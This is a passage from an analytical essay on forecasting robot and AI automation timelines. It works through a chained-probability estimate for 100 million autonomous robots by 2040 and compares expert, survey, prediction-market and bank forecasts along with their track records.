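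A shared cause also raises the chance that all three steps fail from 12.5% to 36%. If the steps were alternative routes and only one had to work, the chance of success would fall from 87.5% to about 64%. For robots, a war over Taiwan could be a shared cause, because it could interrupt supplies of chips, magnets and reducers at the same time.

### Applying the method to robots

The probabilities in this example are invented.

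The forecaster first defines the outcome as at least 100 million autonomous robots, of any shape, each doing as much physical work as a full-time employee by the end of 2040. This definition excludes robot vacuum cleaners. It allows people to staff the factories, so removing human labour from production is no longer a condition.

The forecaster next orders the steps, grouping AI with control because strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Factories go last because companies will build 100 million robots only if customers want them and governments allow them. The AI also needs its own deadline. At the growth rates considered earlier, companies would need about three years to reach 10 million robots a year and another three to bring the total to 100 million. AI that arrived in 2039 would be too late, so the forecaster sets the deadline at the end of 2033.

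The table compares estimates made from today's position with estimates that assume the steps above have succeeded.

| Step | Judged from today | Given the steps above |
|---|---|---|
| AI can control robots in a wide range of jobs by the end of 2033 | 55% | 55% |
| Bodies last long enough to pay for themselves | 50% | 80% |
| Governments and customers accept the robots | 50% | 70% |
| Factories build enough of them by the end of 2040 | 20% | 50% |
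| All four | 2.8% | 15.4% |

The figures on the right are higher because good control makes slower or shorter-lived robot bodies worth buying, useful robots attract customers, and strong demand pays for new reducer factories. If the forecaster has already allowed for war in the factory estimate, taking off another 30% for war would count it twice.

There are other routes besides the main one. The AI could arrive a little late and production could grow unusually fast, or specialised machines could reach 100 million without AI that handles a wide range of jobs. Dividing the possible futures by when the AI arrives keeps these cases from overlapping, so the forecaster can add their probabilities.

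| When AI can control robots in a wide range of jobs | Chance | Chance of 100 million robots in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2033 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% |
| 2034 to 2036 | 15% | 20% | 3.0% |
| Later or never | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

The forecaster then varies the weakest inputs. Changing the factory estimate from 50% to 30% or 70% moves the total to 14% or 26%. Changing the chance of AI by 2033 by 20 points in either direction, while keeping the other cases in the same proportion to each other, moves the total to 16% or 24%. With these numbers, better evidence about factories would improve the forecast slightly more than better evidence about AI.

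The last check estimates the outcome directly, without breaking it into steps. About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint's figures. Even if each of them did a full-time job, which is unlikely, reaching 100 million by the end of 2040 would take more than 14 doublings, or one every 11 to 12 months for 14 years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high. A forecaster who considered only these growth rates might estimate a 10% probability.

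The two methods now disagree by a factor of two. To bring the total down to 10% by changing only the factory step, the forecaster would have to cut that step's estimate from 50% to about 18%. If 18% seems too low, given how fast tank and aircraft production grew in wartime, the direct estimate should go up instead. If 18% seems right, the chained estimate was too high. A forecaster who can't decide should give a range, perhaps 10% to 25%, because none of the inputs is precise enough to justify a figure like 19.9%.

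## Comparing the experts' estimates

A forecaster can check a range like 10% to 25% against other people's estimates if those estimates are for the same outcome, but most aren't. Some are for self-sufficient AI, some are for robots that could do a job, and many are for humanoids sold for any purpose.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives the same event less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

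Cotra expects companies to automate physical work in parallel with software work, and AI to become much more intelligent overall. Lee gives some chance to "never", partly because of a comparison with birds. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, robots may have no equivalent of a finger that heals after a cut, and developing one might take a new kind of technology and several decades. Lee holds this view tentatively and thinks enough smart AI would probably solve the problem.

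Lee's median date for self-sufficiency, about 2076, depends on a capable prototype being a long way off. Someone who accepted his estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use but expected the prototype in 2030 would forecast 100 million robots between 2040 and 2050.

### The survey of AI researchers

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The first question was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the second was about when every occupation would be "fully automatable" in the same sense. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Sarma and colleagues say the second outcome requires economic deployment as well as ability,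 which doesn't match the question respondents were asked.

Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap therefore probably comes from how respondents reacted to the wording. Those asked the second question first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and it is easier to think of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to doing "tasks" in general. Quoting only one of the medians can make the profession look either bullish or sceptical, depending on which is chosen. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers.

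The survey is also old. Researchers answered it in 2023, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the latest large survey. Estimates were already changing quickly in 2023. In the year since the previous survey, the median date for machines being able to do every task had moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The experts' median date for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation was 2050, which is later than the older survey's date for every task, including physical ones. One reason may be that the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed.

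The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Without it, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%), in roughly 2057.

### Prediction platforms

Epoch AI has a series of ten robotics questions on Metaculus. Yann Rivière, who co-wrote Epoch AI's reports on robot production and abilities, announced the series and has written many of the site's robotics questions. On 5 December 2026, the median estimate of 16 forecasters was that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. Another 31 forecasters gave an 80% chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. If both forecasts are right, such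 a project will probably launch before robots can build houses.

These crowds are small, and the estimate for the $500 billion project moved by nine points in a week. A larger group of 85 forecasters gave even odds that an army would deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone before 2031.

By July 2026, 112 Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The estimate was 45% in October 2025. The forecast depends mostly on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video, not on price, because Unitree already sells its G1 robot for about $13,500.

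Different crowds can also disagree about nearly the same question. In October 2025, 53 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of August 2032 for a reliable, general household robot. The middle half of their forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, which implies a somewhat more than 25% chance of such a robot before 2030. Two months later, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* put the chance at 49%.

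The Metaculus estimate for household humanoids is hard to believe. In October 2025, 23 forecasters expected companies to sell 3.47 million of them before 2031, but six months later IDC forecast only about a million humanoids of all kinds from 2025 to 2030.

### Banks, companies and roboticists

Banks and market-research firms mostly forecast how many humanoids companies will make or sell, regardless of what the robots do. Fortune (2026) reports Bank of America's projections, and I-Connect007 reports those of the research firm Berg Insight. JPMorgan's forecast covers only American production (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). Banks can earn fees by financing robot companies, and research firms sell reports to the industry, so both benefit from interest in robots.

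*Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году* ("Will There Be 1 Billion Humanoid Robots on Earth by 2050"), by Губайловский, cites Morgan Stanley on the total number of humanoids. *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* ("Humanoid Robots Predicted to Outnumber Humans in 2083"; Ginanjar, 2026) describes a study by American and European researchers. Musk's prediction is far more aggressive, and ABI Research contrasts it with a market still in its pilot phase. Others with money in robotics are almost as optimistic. In *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), the forecasts for 2040 from Musk, Figure's chief executive Brett Adcock, and the investors Cathie Wood and Vinod Khosla start at a billion humanoids.

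Forecasts for household robots vary widely. Verdict reports that 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan expected robots to do 39% of household chores by 2033. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, thinks the technology for a general-purpose household humanoid is about a decade away. Macquarie's *Are we turning a corner on the humanoid robot age* forecasts that humanoids will enter factories first and homes from the late 2030s to the 2050s.

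Like Brooks, some roboticists expect useful robots that aren't humanoid. Steve Cousins, who runs the Stanford Robotics Center, says in Tom's Guide's *Forget "I, Robot"* that home robots in ten years will probably help caregivers and probably won't be humanoids.

The table sorts the main estimates by outcome.

| Outcome | Forecaster and date | Estimate | Possible financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
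| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, 2026 | More likely than not within 10 years | None apparent |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10% to 20% never | None apparent |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 2116 | Many work in AI |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median 2040 | Works at Google DeepMind |
| Machines outperform people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 2047 | Many work in AI |
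| Robots can build a small house | Metaculus, December 2026 | Median August 2032 | Unknown |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus, October 2025 | Median August 2032 | Unknown |
| Humanoid for household chores | Jonas, 2025 | Around 2035 | Works at a bank |
| Humanoids take over existing manual jobs | Brooks, September 2025 | Not within decades | Co-founded a maker of wheeled warehouse robots |
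| More humanoids than people | Musk | By 2040 | Runs Tesla |
| More humanoids than people | American and European researchers, 2026 | By 2083 | Unknown |
| Humanoids in the world | Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Almost 1 billion by 2050 | Bank |
| Humanoids in the world | Bank of America, 2026 | 3 billion by 2060 | Bank |
| Humanoids shipped per year | IDC, April 2026 | Over 510,000 in 2030 | Sells market research |
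| Humanoids shipped per year | Bank of America, 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | Bank |
| Humanoids shipped per year | Berg Insight, 2026 | 26 million in 2040 | Sells market research |
| Humanoids made per year in the US | JPMorgan, November 2026 | 300,000 to 400,000 in 2030; 1.5 million in 2035 | Bank |

The totals are easier to compare as growth rates. Companies will have made roughly 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If none wear out, Musk's prediction that humanoids will outnumber people by 2040 requires their number to double about every ten months. Morgan Stanley's total requires doubling every 21 months, Bank of America's every 26 months and the 2083 forecast every 40 months. Annual shipments have recently doubled every five to eight months, so Musk's prediction requires growth to stay close to today's pace for another 14 years. The banks' forecasts are closer to the two-year doubling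 time of solar panels.

Berg Insight's starting point seems to be wrong. I-Connect007 reports 16,000 humanoids in 2026, growing by 63.7% a year to 26 million in 2040. But 14 years of growth at that rate would lead to only about 16 million. Fifteen years would lead to 26 million, so the 16,000 is probably the figure for 2025, which would match Denain and Rivière's estimate for that year.

### Track records

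Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who also made the estimate of a billion robots a year from car factories, scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July.

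Forecasts for 2025 were closer to the actual results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecaster expected AI to score 40% on a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the best result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%.

Cautious forecasters have also underestimated humanoid sales. In April 2025, the trade site RoboticsTomorrow published a baseline forecast of just over 40,000 humanoids shipped in 2032. By Counterpoint's count, companies shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026.

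Morgan Stanley also raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026, from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Chinese companies make about 95% of the world's humanoids, so they had probably shipped about 36,000 by the end of September. If the bank counts all of those, they would have to ship another 14,000 in the last quarter to meet its new forecast, slightly fewer than in the third.

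Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robots for 2026 looks much too high by Counterpoint's count, but it would be slightly too low if China's output exceeds 100,000, as a Chinese official expects. How accurate the forecast looks therefore depends on which count is used.

Sales beat expectations, but that doesn't show whether the robots are useful. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* similarly separates the product from the investment in it. Funding for humanoids roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, contrary to State of AI's forecast, and it says it was "right about the product and wrong about the capital". It now tracks whether customers renew their contracts, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance costs.

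Robotics companies have tended to overpromise. In March 2025, Musk said Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year, but according to Omdia it shipped at most a few hundred. According to a comment on the prediction market *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*, Figure planned to deploy 100,000 humanoids by 2028. Figure has since demonstrated a rate of one robot an hour, which would produce fewer than 9,000 a year even if the line never stopped.

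Forecasters who doubted Tesla's promises may also have been wrong about production, though right about autonomy. In June 2025, 151 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots* and gave a 10% chance that Tesla would make 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028. By September 2026, Tesla was making several hundred a week. However, the question also requires the robots to work autonomously, and Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* describes remote operators as crucial to Tesla's factory deployments.

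### Why the estimates differ

Many of the estimates conflict only because they concern different outcomes. Lee could accept every bank forecast for 2030 without changing his view of self-sufficient AI, because a million humanoids that can dance and carry boxes can't keep a chip plant running. Developing a robot that can do a job is also different from having robots do that job everywhere. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Rivière points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots", even if robots were capable of the work.

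Different views of AI progress explain much of the gap between Cotra's estimate and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AI meeting the institute's definition of AGI by 2100, and a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 if it arrived by 2100. Together, these answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Self-sufficient AI would probably need comparable cognitive abilities, so it can't be much more likely than that. An expert with these views would have to reject Cotra's forecast of better than even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years, even if perfect robot bodies already existed. The gap may be somewhat smaller than this suggests, because most of the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it arrives.

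Lee's disagreement with Cotra is more about hardware and the physical world than about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that Lee gave a 70% chance that AI will have the necessary cognitive abilities within 20 years. Since his overall forecast is less than 10%, he would have to put the chance that the other preconditions are met, given such AI, below about 14%. Cotra would have to put that chance above 50%, even if she were certain that AI will have those abilities. Evidence about repairs, hands and supply chains should therefore help settle their dispute more than another improvement in programming would.

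Forecasters also choose different precedents. Lee draws on Starship and Waymo, Cotra on language models, and Todd on wartime factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week.

Each precedent suits a different stage. Waymo is a good guide to robots that work among the public, and the first years of a useful household robot will probably resemble Waymo's more than a wartime buildup. Wartime production is a better guide to what companies could do once almost every employer wanted the same machine. It is little help in predicting when that demand will come, because governments already knew in 1940 that tanks worked.

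### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee named several signs.

| Observation | What it would mean | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot control stagnates | Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later by the robot route | Success rates rose by 30% to 100% between two generations of Google DeepMind's models |
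| Robot hands improve quickly | Cotra would see less of an obstacle in robot bodies | The life of simple linkage hands reportedly rose from half a month to two or three months within a year |
| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair faster than expected | Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner | Prices have fallen, but companies publish few repair records |
| The number of humanoids rises rapidly, even if they aren't very good | Lee would take it as a sign of having been wrong | Shipments almost quadrupled in a year, mostly for uses other than factory work |
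| Robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids | Lee would conclude that people will remain essential | Humanoid production has grown faster than production of other robots |
| Machines take over more of AI's supply chain | Cotra expects this if she is right, and would expect slower progress without it | Robots load machines and carry parts, but nobody has counted how many people AI still needs |

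Lee chose rising numbers of robots as a test of whether cheap humanoids can do most tasks. The numbers have arguably risen enough already, but robots performing on stage are weak evidence of that ability. A fairer test would count only robots that do paid physical work without remote help. The roughly 4,000 that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 are a better starting point, though some of them may have had remote operators.

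No single sign should close a gap this wide. A forecaster can update a probability by multiplying its odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign if the event is coming})}{P(\text{sign if it is not})}$$

Suppose Lee gave self-sufficient AI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 19, and then saw a sign that was three times as likely to appear if such AI was coming in that time as if it wasn't. His estimate would rise to 14%. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 32%, and a third to 59%. But better AI could improve robot control, hand design and sales together, so three signs with that common cause should raise his estimate less than three independent ones.
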